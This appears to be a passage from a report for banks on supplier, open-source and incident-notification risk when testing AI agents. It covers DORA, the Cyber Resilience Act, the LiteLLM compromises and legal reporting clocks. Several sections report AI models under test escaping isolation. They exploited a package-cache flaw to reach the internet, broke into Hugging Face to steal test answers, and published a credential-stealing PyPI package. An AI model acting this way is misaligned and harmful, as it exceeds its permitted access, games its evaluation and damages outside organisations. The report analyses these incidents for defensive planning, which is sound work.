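A bank can also depend too heavily on one developer. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a US government order barring foreign nationals from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. The ban covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including those employed by Anthropic (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) says that it had to disable both models for every customer to comply.

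Anthropic announced the return of Fable 5 on 30 June, 18 days after the order. Mythos 5 had come back a few days earlier for more than 100 selected American companies and federal agencies. A European bank whose agent ran on Fable 5 would have gone without the model for the whole period. The notice terms in its contract would have helped little, because Anthropic had no warning either.

A single customer can lose access too. According to a news article republished by Rep. Liccardo's office, Anthropic revoked a South Korean telecoms company's access to Mythos after the US government became concerned about it.

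Anthropic's other models stayed available in June, so a bank that had already tested its agent on one of them could have switched that evening. A model from another developer would protect the bank against more kinds of failure, including an order that covered all of Anthropic's models. But it costs more to maintain, because the bank has to repeat its tests on the second model and keep them up to date. For a customer-service agent, the cheapest fallback may be enough trained staff to answer the most urgent questions by phone.

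### Direct oversight of critical providers

DORA requires each firm to assess its dependence on a supplier. A bank can't easily find out how many others rely on the same company, but supervisors can by combining the registers. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) describes how the ESAs did this to choose the EU's first critical third-party providers.

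Under DORA, EU regulators decide which technology suppliers are critical based on how much a supplier's failure would disrupt financial services, how important its customers are, how much they rely on it for critical functions, and how hard it would be to replace. RegTech Analyst's *Who are critical ICT third-party providers under DORA?* says that a supplier has six weeks to object and that companies serving only their own group or a single country are exempt. The November 2025 list has 19 suppliers. TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA* mentions Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, as well as data centre operators, telecoms companies and financial technology specialists.

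The UK followed on 13 July 2026, designating four companies from the Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle groups. The Bank of England, the PRA and the FCA oversee them jointly and can make rules for them, demand information and investigate. According to the Treasury's press release, *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers*, this oversight covers only systemic services for the financial sector, and more companies could be designated.

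Neither list includes Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta or Irregular. The authorities designated Google, Microsoft and Amazon as providers of cloud and other technology services, though they also develop AI models. It isn't clear how far the oversight covers the models they sell through those services, but it may cover more in future. The European Supervisory Authorities have asked critical providers how they manage the risks of frontier AI and plan to cover the subject in their 2027 examinations.

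A large developer could qualify once enough banks depend on its models for critical functions. A tester like Irregular probably wouldn't, because its main customers are developers. Few banks are likely to list it in their registers, so supervisors who use that data to find concentration would miss a case like Irregular's.

The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) says that firms must still carry out due diligence, manage their risks and plan for failures when they use a designated supplier, and that designation is not the same as authorisation. A bank therefore can't treat a supplier's place on the list as proof of quality.

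The overseers also have limited resources. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* reports that the ESAs initially have about 30 supervisors for the 19 providers, though national authorities also contribute staff to the examination teams. As a last resort, national authorities can order firms to stop using a critical provider, so a bank that buys from one needs an exit plan at least as much as other banks do.

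### Who can see, change and stop each layer

The bank's agent and its test depend on several layers, and the bank fully controls only the first.

| Layer | Who can see inside it | Who can change it | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's links to accounts and email | Bank | Bank | Bank |
| The AI model | Developer | Developer | Developer; the bank can also stop using it |
| The machines that run the model | Developer and its host | Developer and its host | Developer or its host |
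| The program that generates attacks | Tester | Tester | Tester or bank, under the approval record |
| The test network | Tester and cloud company | Tester and cloud company | Tester or cloud company |
| Logins for the tester's staff | Tester | Tester | Tester; the bank can cancel any it issued |

The bank can improve its position in the second row by opening its own account with the developer and issuing the tester a separate key for the test. It can then cancel the key at any hour without anyone else's help. Cancelling it would stop the copied agent, but would not stop the attack program or recall messages already sent.

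The Mythos reports matter most to the bank in the last row. The tester should give each person a separate login that opens only this test, and send the bank their names. The logins should expire when the approval does. The bank should also ask whether any of those people work for another company, because the tester may have contractors of its own.

The test network is the weakest point, because the bank can neither see its logs nor disconnect it. The cloud company takes instructions from the tester, its customer, and would be right to refuse an unverified caller who claims to work for the bank. The tester can fix part of this by registering the bank's duty security officer with the cloud company as someone who may order a disconnection.

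A more thorough solution is for the bank to rent the machines itself and lend them to the tester. The cloud company then becomes the bank's own supplier, and the bank gets the logs and can disconnect the machines. This takes the bank some engineering time, and the unfamiliar environment may slow the tester down. If the bank's engineers now set the network rules, the tester should check them before the first run, which reverses the earlier division of work.

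## Open-source components as routes into and out of a system

Whoever sets the network rules for the bank's test also has to decide how software gets onto the machines. The open-source program that generates the attacks depends on components that other people wrote. Any of these components can bring harmful code into the test environment, and the connection used to download them can become a route out of it.

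### How software reaches a test machine

Programmers rarely write a whole program themselves. They list the components it needs, and an installer fetches them from a package registry. Each component has its own list, so the installer repeats the process until nothing is missing. A program that names ten components can end up with hundreds, most of which the programmers never chose. Unless the list gives exact versions, the installer usually takes the newest. Some components also run code as soon as they are installed, before anyone starts the program.

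The people who write open-source code decide what goes into its next version, and anyone may read, copy and change the code. A registry only distributes it. PyPI, the main public registry for Python packages, can remove a package but does not write it or approve it in advance. Many companies also run a package cache, often commercial software, which fetches packages from registries and keeps copies for the company's own machines. The cache's vendor has to repair flaws in the cache itself but has no control over the packages its customers store there.

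A test machine that gets its packages from a cache needs no internet connection of its own, which is the main security argument for using a cache. But the cache itself usually has a connection so that it can fetch packages it hasn't stored yet, and it can therefore link the test to the outside world. Engineers can easily overlook this link when they think of the cache as storage, and trying to load an outside web page from each test machine would not reveal it.

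### The package cache in OpenAI's test

In July 2026 OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack, with the usual safeguards reduced. OpenAI (2026) describes the test environment as highly isolated, with network access only for installing packages through a cache that OpenAI hosted. The models found a previously unknown flaw in the cache, a JFrog product called Artifactory, and used it to reach the internet. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, broke into its systems and took the answers from a database.

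According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials used by Hugging Face's services. The company found no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI later found that its models had also entered four accounts at four other online services during the incident, and a few more during other tests.

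JFrog could repair the cache and OpenAI could disconnect it, but Hugging Face could do neither and had no reason to know the cache existed.

Using a cache was still a reasonable choice, because it is safer than letting every test machine contact public registries. OpenAI also couldn't have installed a fix for a flaw that nobody had discovered. But it could have loaded the packages beforehand and disconnected the cache while the models were running. That would have made the test less realistic, but OpenAI accepted a similar tradeoff after the incident, when it tightened its controls even though this slowed research.

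JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) argues that repair speed is now the leading factor in security. OpenAI was running a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event, but the fix came too late for Hugging Face. Fast repair mainly protects people the next attacker would have reached.

Even that protection depends on who runs the software. JFrog could update its cloud customers' systems itself, but customers that ran their own installations, like OpenAI, had to install the fix themselves. Some customers who had patched in July probably had to patch again. Canada's cybersecurity agency, the Cyber Centre, warned in its *JFrog security advisory (AV26-867)* (2026) that attackers were reportedly exploiting a flaw in the same product, and by mid-September the US authorities had listed three such flaws.

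### The harmful package in Irregular's test

In one of Irregular's tests, an attack spread outside the exercise through a public registry. Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful package on PyPI, where it was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. A security company whose scanner installed the package was affected most. The package copied the company's credentials, and Claude used them to reach more of its systems. Anthropic says Claude did not know the company existed when it uploaded the package.

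PyPI, which had no part in the test, automatically removed the package before Anthropic and Irregular knew that the test had an internet connection. The removal prevented further downloads, but it could not undo what the package had done on the 15 systems or cancel the stolen credentials. Anthropic later gave PyPI the technical details and tried to contact the three organisations that its models had broken into. Anthropic did not say whether anyone had told the owners of the other 14 systems.

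An approver should also consider the incident when a tester asks to connect to a registry. Even if the tester only wants to download files, the connection could also allow uploads, because anyone with an account can publish on PyPI, as on GitHub. Some registries use separate addresses for uploads and downloads, so a firewall may be able to allow downloads and block uploads.

### The LiteLLM compromise

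The best-documented compromise of an open-source AI component in 2026 involved LiteLLM, a library that connects applications to AI services from many developers. A bank's customer-service agent might well use such a library. According to PyPI's incident report (2026), users typically install LiteLLM 15 to 20 million times a week.

On 24 March attackers published two harmful versions of LiteLLM on PyPI. These versions searched for passwords and access keys and sent them to the attackers. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traces the compromise to Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM ran as part of its release process. Attackers had compromised Trivy first, and apparently used credentials stolen that way to publish under LiteLLM's name.

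The published figures for the attack differ. LiteLLM says the versions were available for about 40 minutes, while PyPI gives 2 hours and 32 minutes and more than 119,000 downloads. Willison (2026), in *LiteLLM Hack*, cites Daniel Hnyk's count of 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. A firm checking its exposure should use the widest range. LiteLLM advises that anyone who installed or upgraded the package that day between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC may be affected.

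Download numbers are also a poor measure of how many victims there were, because one company's automated systems can download the same package many times a day. *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (Ofonagoro, 2026) gives a more useful estimate, though it came five months later and counts organisations whose credentials may have been exposed.

Mercor, which recruits experts in fields such as medicine and law to produce training data for AI models, confirmed that it was affected. Its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Nolan (2026), in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, reports that Mercor called itself "one of thousands of companies" hit through LiteLLM. Lapsus$, an extortion gang, then claimed to have up to four terabytes of Mercor's data and published samples. Mercor did not answer questions about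 that claim, and it was unclear how the gang had got the data.

Meta soon paused its work with Mercor indefinitely, according to WIRED reporting summarised in TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach*. OpenAI continued its projects with Mercor but investigated whether the breach had exposed its training data. The experts Mercor recruits were also at risk, because the breach may have exposed users' data and Meta's pause presumably meant less work for some of them.

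Meta could have vetted Mercor thoroughly and still not heard of Trivy. To learn of it, Meta would have had to ask which components Mercor used and how the makers of each one built and released it. Few customers ask about the release process, and a small supplier might not know.

| Case | Who could repair the component | Who could cut it off | Outsiders exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package cache in OpenAI's test | JFrog | OpenAI | Hugging Face; holders of accounts at other services |
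| Harmful package in Irregular's test | Nobody, as it had no legitimate version | PyPI could remove it; Irregular could close the test's connection | Owners of 15 systems |
| LiteLLM in March | LiteLLM's maintainers | PyPI could remove it; each user could uninstall it | Mercor and other users; their customers and workers |

### A second attack in October

LiteLLM tightened its release process after March, but attackers succeeded again on 21 October. This time, the project's own release system "built, signed and published" the harmful version, according to LiteLLM's incident log. Martin (2026) explains in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* that in May LiteLLM accidentally published a file containing an important access key. Staff noticed and removed the file but never cancelled the key, and an attacker used it five months later.

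The package was available on PyPI for about two hours, and the security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing which AI models the stolen cloud credentials could reach. A firm that learned of the attack the next morning and only uninstalled the package would have left those credentials working.

In March, LiteLLM's official container image (a ready-made bundle of the program and its components) used fixed versions and was safe. In October, the attackers' version also reached the store for container images. Users who had switched to the official image after March because it seemed safer could have been affected if they installed the new release. Customers with LiteLLM's private paid edition were unaffected.

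### No contract with the authors

A firm that uses an open-source component has a licence but often no contract for services. The licence typically offers the software "as is" and excludes the authors' liability as far as the law allows. The authors usually don't have to tell the firm about a break-in or let anyone inspect their work. Some are volunteers, and strangers may press them to accept harmful changes, as an AI agent did in AISI's test.

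Calling this negligence would be unfair, because the developers gave their code away and promised nothing. A volunteer who receives a bank's 200-question security form can reasonably ignore it. The firm can also read and repair the code without permission, a right that commercial suppliers rarely grant. But few firms have the staff to do this for hundreds of components, which limits how useful the right is.

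Some open-source projects have a company behind them. LiteLLM, for example, has a chief executive, a security director and paying customers. A bank that depends on such a component can buy support and negotiate a promise that the company will notify it of compromises. This costs money and may not prevent an attack, but it gives the bank someone to contact.

When a supplier builds a component into its own service, the bank can rely on its contract with that supplier. Mercor's customers, for example, could demand answers from Mercor without an agreement with LiteLLM. The bank's contract with the tester should therefore make the tester responsible for every component it chooses and require it to pass on any warning about one. If the bank's own engineers chose the component, no supplier contract covers it, and the bank has to take responsibility for it and watch for warnings itself.

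DORA's detailed rules on technology risk require firms to track the open-source libraries used in services that support critical or important functions, including their versions and available updates. The bank must do this even though there is no supplier to sign a contract with.

The bank can also help pay for the security work it relies on. PyPI receives 700 to 800 new projects a day, and an outside programme, Alpha-Omega, funds the two security specialists who wrote PyPI's incident report. A modest contribution from each bank that uses Python would probably reduce risk more than another round of questionnaires.

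### What the Cyber Resilience Act changes

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation 2024/2847, sets security duties for companies that supply software and connected devices commercially in the EU. It became law in December 2024, but its main duties start later.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 11 September 2026 | Manufacturers must report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting, and severe security incidents, to the authorities and inform affected users |
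| 11 December 2027 | Manufacturers must design products securely, check the components they build in, keep a component inventory and repair flaws throughout a support period, normally at least five years |

The reporting duty also covers products that were already on the market. It probably covers JFrog's self-hosted cache, which is a commercial product, but the July incident happened before the duty began. A similar incident now might not count as active exploitation, because the Act's definition refers to a "malicious actor" and it isn't clear that a model under test is one. LiteLLM's October compromise happened after the duty began. The company behind LiteLLM probably had to report it if the Act treats the company as a manufacturer, which seems likely because it sells a paid edition.

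From December 2027, a manufacturer that builds an open-source component into a product must take due care in choosing it. If the manufacturer finds a flaw in the component, it must tell the maintainers and share the relevant code for any fix it writes. The Act therefore puts most of the responsibility on the company that sells the finished product, which is better able to handle it than a volunteer maintainer.

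Volunteers who supply software outside any commercial activity have no duties under the Act. The Act places lighter duties on "open-source software stewards", organisations such as foundations that support a project over the long term without selling it. Stewards need a security policy and must co-operate with the authorities, but the authorities can't fine them. Merely hosting packages on a public registry does not count as supplying them commercially.

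The Act narrows the gap in notice for a bank that buys commercial software, but it doesn't give the bank a contractual right to audit anyone. Manufacturers don't have to give customers the component inventory, so the bank should ask for it in the contract. The inventory only has to list top-level components, so it could leave out LiteLLM if LiteLLM came in as part of another component. A model that the bank reaches only over the internet may fall outside the Act, because it covers online services mainly when they form part of a product.

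### What supervisors ask about open source

Financial supervisors took up the subject in 2026 because AI models had made it faster to find and exploit flaws. In a joint statement on 15 May, the Bank of England, the FCA and HM Treasury asked firms to manage AI-related cyber risks from suppliers and open-source software, and to be able to monitor and repair flaws that originate outside the firm. A&O Shearman's *BoE, FCA and HMT joint statement on AI frontier models* (2026) adds that firms should deal with flaws faster, more often and at scale, while limiting the operational risks of working that fast.

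The European Central Bank wrote to the largest banks in July. The letter's short-term priority, as quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Frontier AI*, was to protect internet-facing systems, "including third-party software and open-source components". The banks had until the end of October to submit an action plan, which makes the letter the most demanding of the statements for those that received it.

On 31 July the European Supervisory Authorities suggested measures for the whole financial sector, but only as examples. The measures include monitoring dependencies such as open-source libraries and keeping a continuously updated inventory that covers AI components.

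The authorities suggest that firms "assess, monitor, and enforce cybersecurity standards" across the supply chain, including open-source communities. This is hard to apply because a bank can assess and monitor a volunteer project but cannot enforce standards on it. The bank can instead offer the project money or engineers, keep its own repaired copy, or stop using the component. Any of these would give a supervisor better evidence than a policy that claims to bind the volunteers.

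### Inventories and fixed versions

A component inventory, often called a software bill of materials, lists the components in a program and their versions. When news of a compromise breaks, a firm can use its inventory to check within minutes whether it is exposed. In May attackers published a harmful version of a library for using Mistral's AI models. LiteLLM's developers knew that their software did not use that library, so they could tell users that they were unaffected.

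An inventory's usefulness depends on what it covers. A list of the components in LiteLLM would not normally include Trivy, which LiteLLM used to check its releases but did not ship to users. A list for OpenAI's test program would not have included the package cache. The bank should therefore also list the tools that build, check and deliver its software. An inventory also goes out of date unless a program regenerates it with every change.

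Fixing a version means telling the installer to use exactly that one. PyPI estimates that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations instead fetched the newest version each time. Based on PyPI's figure for how long the harmful versions were available in March, a machine that fetched the newest version once a day, at a random time, would have had about an 11% chance of getting one of them. A system rebuilt every hour in the same way would have been certain to get one.

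The firm also has to pin indirect components to specific versions. Hnyk identified 2,337 packages that depended on LiteLLM, and 88% of them did not pin its version in a way that would have avoided the attack. The main drawback of pinning is that a pinned version keeps its flaws, so a firm that pins everything and never updates it will eventually be running software with flaws that attackers know about.

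### Checked copies and rapid patching

A firm can check a copy of a file by comparing its checksum, a short code calculated from the file's contents, with the one recorded at approval. PyPI recommends lock files, which record exact versions and their checksums. The comparison detects changes made after approval, but a firm that first approved LiteLLM on the morning of 24 March might have recorded the checksum of a harmful version.

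A digital signature shows which key or release system produced a file. In March, the attackers appear to have bypassed LiteLLM's normal release process, and a signature check can reveal such a bypass. In October, the harmful version came through that process with a signature, so it could have passed the same check. The firm therefore still has to examine what signed software does.

Rapid patching closes known flaws before attackers can use them. Pinsent Masons quotes the EU's financial risk board as saying that attackers can now prepare an exploit "in a matter of minutes or hours", where it used to take experts days or weeks. But a firm that installs every new version immediately will also install harmful ones.

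PyPI suggests a "cooldown", a waiting period of, for example, three days before the installer accepts a new release. The year's cases support this suggestion. Telnyx, another popular package, was compromised in the same campaign as LiteLLM in March.

| Harmful release | Time on PyPI |
|---|---|
| Claude's package | About 1 hour |
| LiteLLM, October | About 2 hours |
| LiteLLM, March | 2 hours 32 minutes, by PyPI's count |
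| Telnyx, March | 3 hours 42 minutes |

Even a one-day wait would have avoided all four attacks. These cases probably overstate the benefit of waiting, because the best-known attacks tend to be those that somebody noticed quickly. A harmful release that stays hidden for a month would outlast any practical waiting period. Waiting also depends on someone else examining new packages first. The security company in Irregular's test did this as part of its business, and the attack hit its scanner.

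The sensible compromise is to wait before installing new releases, except for urgent security fixes. PyPI notes that two common update tools already do this. The exception should require a published warning about the flaw, since an attacker can call any release urgent. The European authorities also recommend testing automatic patches and keeping a way to return to the previous version.

Patching does not revoke credentials that attackers have already taken. LiteLLM told affected users to replace every password and key on the machine, and its own failure to cancel one key led to the October attack. The bank can limit this damage beforehand by giving each machine only the credentials it needs. Limiting outgoing connections to a short list of permitted destinations also helps, because malware that finds a password may be unable to send it to the attacker.

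The tester should download the components for the bank's test on a separate machine at least three days before the first run, then scan the files and record their checksums. If an urgent fix for the test program appears on Tuesday, the tester has to stop testing, install it and get a new approval. The bank can't pause its live agent as easily, so it needs someone on duty, including at weekends, with the authority to skip the waiting period or switch the agent off.

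## Who owns an incident and when others must be told

An incident owner needs the power to stop the test, investigate and notify others. Usually no single company has all of these powers, so the companies have to divide them up beforehand. For example, the person on duty at the bank can switch the agent off but may not know what it has already done. The tester has the records of the attacks, and the cloud company has the network logs.

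### Dividing the work between four parties

| Party | The part it should own | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tester | Stopping the run, keeping the records and making the first phone calls | It usually sees the activity first |
| Developer | Withdrawing the model if necessary, and checking for similar activity at its other testers | Only the developer can compare all its testers |
| Deploying firm | Deciding whether the law requires a report, and telling its supervisor and customers | These are its own legal duties |
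| Affected outsider | Repairing its systems and warning its own users | Only the outsider knows what its systems held |

A test before release has no deploying firm, so the developer has to decide what to report under the frontier AI laws.

The role of affected outside organisations in responding to an incident is easy to overlook. In the most serious incident that Anthropic reported in July, Claude got into a company's database containing several hundred rows of live data. The company was best placed to work out whom the data concerned and warn them. But none of the affected organisations had noticed the intrusions, so the company couldn't start this work until someone told it what had happened.

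If each party handles its own part of an incident, there may be nobody in charge of the whole. OpenAI wrote in August that "affected third parties were notified" about the incident at Irregular, but didn't say who had notified them. Models from several developers had attacked the same website. Its owner could have received a separate, partial account from each developer, or heard nothing because each developer expected Irregular to do the notifying.

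One party should therefore coordinate. In a test before release, the tester is the best choice for the first few hours, because it has the records and knows which other customers use the same machines. But the tester may have caused the incident, which would give it a reason to play it down. So the developer should be free to contact the outsider itself if the tester hasn't done so by an agreed time. In the bank's test, the bank should coordinate, because the messages carry its name and it has to answer to the supervisor.

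The coordinator must be able to act without waiting for a director. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *SS1/26* (2026) sets out what the PRA expects of banks and insurers when they report incidents. The PRA makes a senior manager responsible for the reporting process but doesn't expect that manager to approve each report. The bank could similarly make its head of security answerable for the process and let the duty security officer send the first notice alone.

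### Five moments in an incident

An incident can be days old before anyone outside hears of it. AISI's incident in July shows where the time goes.

| Moment | Meaning | In AISI's incident |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | The unauthorised activity begins | 25 July at the earliest |
| Detection | A person or a monitor picks up a sign of it | Morning of 28 July, when monitoring flagged unusual data transfers |
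| Awareness | Someone is reasonably sure that an incident has happened | Soon afterwards, when staff found harmful code proposed to a real project |
| Classification | The organisation decides how serious the incident is and which rules apply | The same day, when AISI declared a security incident |
| Notification | The organisation tells someone outside | 3 August for OpenAI |

Detection and awareness can be minutes apart, as AISI found, or much further apart if nobody reads the alert. Awareness is the hardest of the five to put a date on. An analyst may suspect an incident on Monday, but a manager may not believe it until Tuesday, and the company's lawyers may not accept it until Thursday. A contract can avoid a dispute over the date by counting from when anyone working on the test first suspects an incident.

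A notification clock is the time allowed for reporting an incident, counted from an event that the rule or contract defines. The starting event can matter more than the number of hours. For example, if a firm must report within 24 hours of classifying an incident and takes 60 hours to classify it, the firm can report 84 hours after becoming aware of it. That is 12 hours later than a 72-hour limit counted from awareness would allow.

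### The legal clocks

The table gives the first deadline under each set of rules.

| Rule and version | First deadline | The clock starts when | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| DORA, reporting rules of 2025 | 4 hours, and within 24 hours of awareness | The firm classifies the incident as major | Financial supervisor |
| NIS2, EU cybersecurity law of 2022 | 24 hours for an early warning; 72 hours for a fuller report | The organisation becomes aware of a significant incident | National incident response team or cybersecurity authority |
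| GDPR, EU data protection law of 2016 | 72 hours, where feasible | The organisation that controls the data becomes aware of a breach | Data protection authority |
| UK financial rules, from 18 March 2027 | 24 hours | The firm determines that the incident meets a reporting threshold | PRA, FCA or both |
| The same UK rules, for payment service providers | 4 hours | The firm first detects the incident | FCA |
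| US bank notification rule of 2021 | 36 hours | The bank determines that a reportable incident has occurred | Its main federal regulator |
| New York financial cybersecurity rules, as amended in 2023 | 72 hours | The firm determines that a reportable incident has occurred | State Department of Financial Services |
| EU AI Act of 2024, high-risk systems | Usually 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for the most widespread or disruptive cases | The provider becomes aware of a serious incident | National market surveillance authority |
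| EU code of practice of 2025, most capable models | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The developer becomes aware that its model was involved | EU AI Office |
| California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026 | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The developer discovers a critical safety incident | State Office of Emergency Services; a suitable authority in urgent cases |
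| New York's RAISE Act, due to apply from January 2027 | 72 hours | The developer learns of or establishes a safety incident | An office in the Department of Financial Services |

The DORA and UK entries follow the official texts current in December 2026. The other entries follow the version named, so a firm should check for later amendments before copying a number into a contract. The RAISE Act entry needs the most care because New York's legislators reworked the act after first passing it.

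*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025) sets the DORA limits. A firm must report as early as possible and meet both limits in the table. If it classifies the incident as major only after the first 24 hours, it has four hours from that decision to report. A second report is due within 72 hours of the first, even if nothing has changed, and a final one within a month of the latest update to the second. Some smaller firms may wait until noon on the next working day if a deadline falls on a weekend or holiday. Banks don't get this extra time for the first two reports.

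For a bank, DORA's reporting duty replaces the one in NIS2 but not the one in the GDPR. A data breach can therefore require reports to two authorities, with different deadlines and forms.

Like DORA, the UK rules set an outer limit for reporting. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Operational Incident Reporting* (2026) tells firms to report as soon as practicable rather than wait the full 24 hours. The PRA accepts that a firm may need longer when an incident takes up all its resources. The new rules apply alongside UK data protection law and, where it applies, DORA, as Morgan Lewis' *Looking Ahead* (2026) points out, so an international bank must still make any reports those laws require.

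UK firms already have a general duty to tell their regulators anything those regulators would reasonably expect to know, and that duty will continue after March.

The EU's reporting deadlines may also change. Bird & Bird's *Digital Omnibus package* describes a European Commission proposal to extend the GDPR limit from 72 to 96 hours and require reports to the authority only for breaches that pose a high risk to people. Firms would file reports under the GDPR, NIS2 and DORA through one EU entry point. Agence Europe reported in May that a draft circulating among the member states replaced this with national entry points. The member states settled their position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), but still had to negotiate with the European Parliament. Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026) stressed in November that no obligation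 had yet changed. A bank signing a contract this month should therefore plan for the current 72-hour limit.

The AI Act's timetable is also changing. Digital Policy Alert (2026) records a provisional agreement in May on new application dates for parts of the Act, followed by a vote in Parliament in June. Providers of high-risk systems should check when the reporting duty starts to apply to them. The bank's customer-service agent probably isn't high-risk, since it answers questions and doesn't decide who gets a loan.

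### Tests that harm only a stranger

Suppose the test does nothing except send alarming messages to an online shop that has no account with the bank. The bank's systems keep working and no customer data leaks, so most of the notification deadlines in the table would never start.

DORA's reporting deadlines start running when an incident compromises the firm's own systems and harms its data or services. The UK definition requires disruption to the firm's operations that affects an "end user external to the firm" or that user's data. The shop is external but doesn't use any of the bank's services. The American bank rule covers serious disruption to a bank's own business, and New York's financial rules similarly depend on an effect on the regulated firm, even when the incident starts at a supplier.

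The frontier AI laws in California and New York don't cover the shop's case because its loss, like the harm from the break-ins during Irregular's tests, is far too small. The EU code of practice comes closer, with a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. But signing the code is voluntary, and it is debatable whether a break-in by a model under test would count as a serious incident. The AI Act also excludes much of the testing done before release.

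If a model under test reads another company's user records and the GDPR applies, that company normally has to assess the breach and report it, even if it did nothing wrong. Its 72 hours to report start when it becomes aware of the breach, which may be when the developer or tester calls. It therefore needs the dates, the affected systems and a copy of the relevant records in the first call or very soon afterwards.

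A regulator may still expect to be told about the attack on the shop. The Financial Conduct Authority says firms need not use the new form for a near-miss, but should consider whether their general duty requires them to mention it. A bank whose AI agent had attacked a third party during a test would be unwise to assume that its supervisor wouldn't want to know. However, the general duty sets no fixed number of hours, and it covers telling the supervisor but doesn't require the bank to tell the shop.

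Because of these gaps, the bank and the tester have to write the duty to warn the shop into their own contract, though the shop may still have a legal claim.

### How long the companies took

| Incident | Time before anyone at the developer or tester found it | Time from then to the first outside notice with a published date |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's first three | About three to four months for the earliest | Three days, to Irregular and the victims |
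| Anthropic's fourth | At least six months | Not published |
| AISI's | Up to three days | Six days, to OpenAI |

Anthropic began its review on Thursday 23 July and stopped all its hacking tests that day. It identified the first three incidents on Friday. On Monday 27 July it notified Irregular and tried to notify the three affected organisations, but by 30 July it had reached only two of them. Three days including a weekend is fairly quick for an investigation but slower for a warning, which mattered because Irregular had other customers. If any of them were running tests that weekend on machines with the same open connection, an immediate call to Irregular could have stopped those tests too.

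Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular contacted OpenAI two days later. Irregular may have needed that time to establish which customers' models had done what. It could have told every customer to pause before it knew, but it is unclear from the published accounts whether it did.

The earliest of Anthropic's first three incidents happened in April, and the victims were notified 88 to 117 days later. Only three of those days came after Anthropic had identified the incident, so a one-hour deadline for notification would have cut the total by about 3%. Detection took longer for the fourth incident, which happened in January and which Anthropic found in August while gathering records for METR. Infosecurity Magazine dates the public disclosure to 9 September.

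AISI, by contrast, found the activity within about three days, but OpenAI learned of it six days later. AISI spent the intervening days searching the records of all its runs. It was right to stop the test first, but a two-line message on 28 July would have let OpenAI use those six days to check whether its other testers also gave models open internet access.

Hugging Face's security team detected the activity and began containing it before OpenAI, the company responsible, disclosed it, ComplexDiscovery reports. The incident owner therefore needs a way to receive warnings as well as send them. The bank can publish a security phone number that someone answers at night, and include it in every message the agent sends during the test. The messages should never leave the test, but if one does, the recipient will know whom to call.

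Irregular now plans faster information sharing between the parties, according to CyberScoop. The monitors that Anthropic asks its outside testers to run should detect incidents much sooner. But Anthropic's published list of practices sets no deadline for the person who gets an alert to tell Anthropic, and it doesn't specify who then tells the outsider.

### The bank's incident, hour by hour

In the invented example, a late change to the test machines sent the agent's messages to a real online shop, which closed its order system for two days and lost €300,000. Suppose the change also connected the copied agent to the bank's live account system, so that some messages contained real customers' details. The same change disabled the automatic alerts. The contract requires the tester to phone the bank within an hour of first suspecting an incident.

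| Time | What happens | Effect on the clocks |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 10:00 | The first message reaches the shop | Occurrence; no clock starts |
| Tuesday 13:00 | The tester's analyst notices replies from a real company and stops the test | Detection; the contract's one hour starts |
| Tuesday 14:00 | The analyst phones the bank's duty security officer | Awareness; DORA's 24 hours start |
| Tuesday 14:30 | The officer phones the shop | No law in the table requires this call |
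| Tuesday 18:00 | Engineers confirm that customers' details leaked | The GDPR's 72 hours start now at the latest |
| Tuesday 22:00 | The bank classifies the incident as major, given the data loss and likely cost | DORA's 4 hours start |
| Wednesday 01:00 | The bank sends its first report to the financial supervisor | One hour before the deadline |
| Friday 14:00 | Deadline for the data protection authority, counted cautiously from the first call | The later count would give until 18:00 |
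| Saturday 01:00 | DORA's second report is due | A bank gets no weekend extension |

The bank must send its first report by 02:00 on Wednesday, four hours after it classified the incident, because that deadline comes before the one set 24 hours after it became aware of the incident. If the bank had classified the incident at 12:00 on Wednesday, the 24-hour limit would have left it only two hours to write the report.

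The bank may also have to tell customers. The GDPR requires it to tell people directly, without undue delay, if the breach is likely to put them at high risk. DORA requires it to tell clients when a major incident affects their financial interests. Neither law requires the bank to tell a shop that isn't a client and whose own data is safe.

The 14:30 call may be the most valuable step of the day. The shop closed its order system because it suspected a break-in. If the bank explains the messages within five hours of the first one, the shop may be able to reopen that evening and avoid most of its loss.

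### Working out the supplier's deadline

A bank can work backwards from its legal limit to find the latest time at which its supplier must call:

Supplier's deadline = legal limit − time to assess the incident − time to draft and approve the report

The bank in the example took eight hours to assess the incident and three to write the report. If it wants to inform its supervisor within 24 hours of the tester detecting the incident, the tester has 24 − 8 − 3 = 13 hours to notify the bank. If the tester called at 02:00 on Wednesday, the bank could classify the incident at 10:00 and report it at 13:00, 24 hours after the analyst noticed the replies.

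| Limit, counted from the supplier's detection | Assessment | Drafting and approval | Left for the supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 hours (DORA) | 8 hours | 3 hours | 13 hours |
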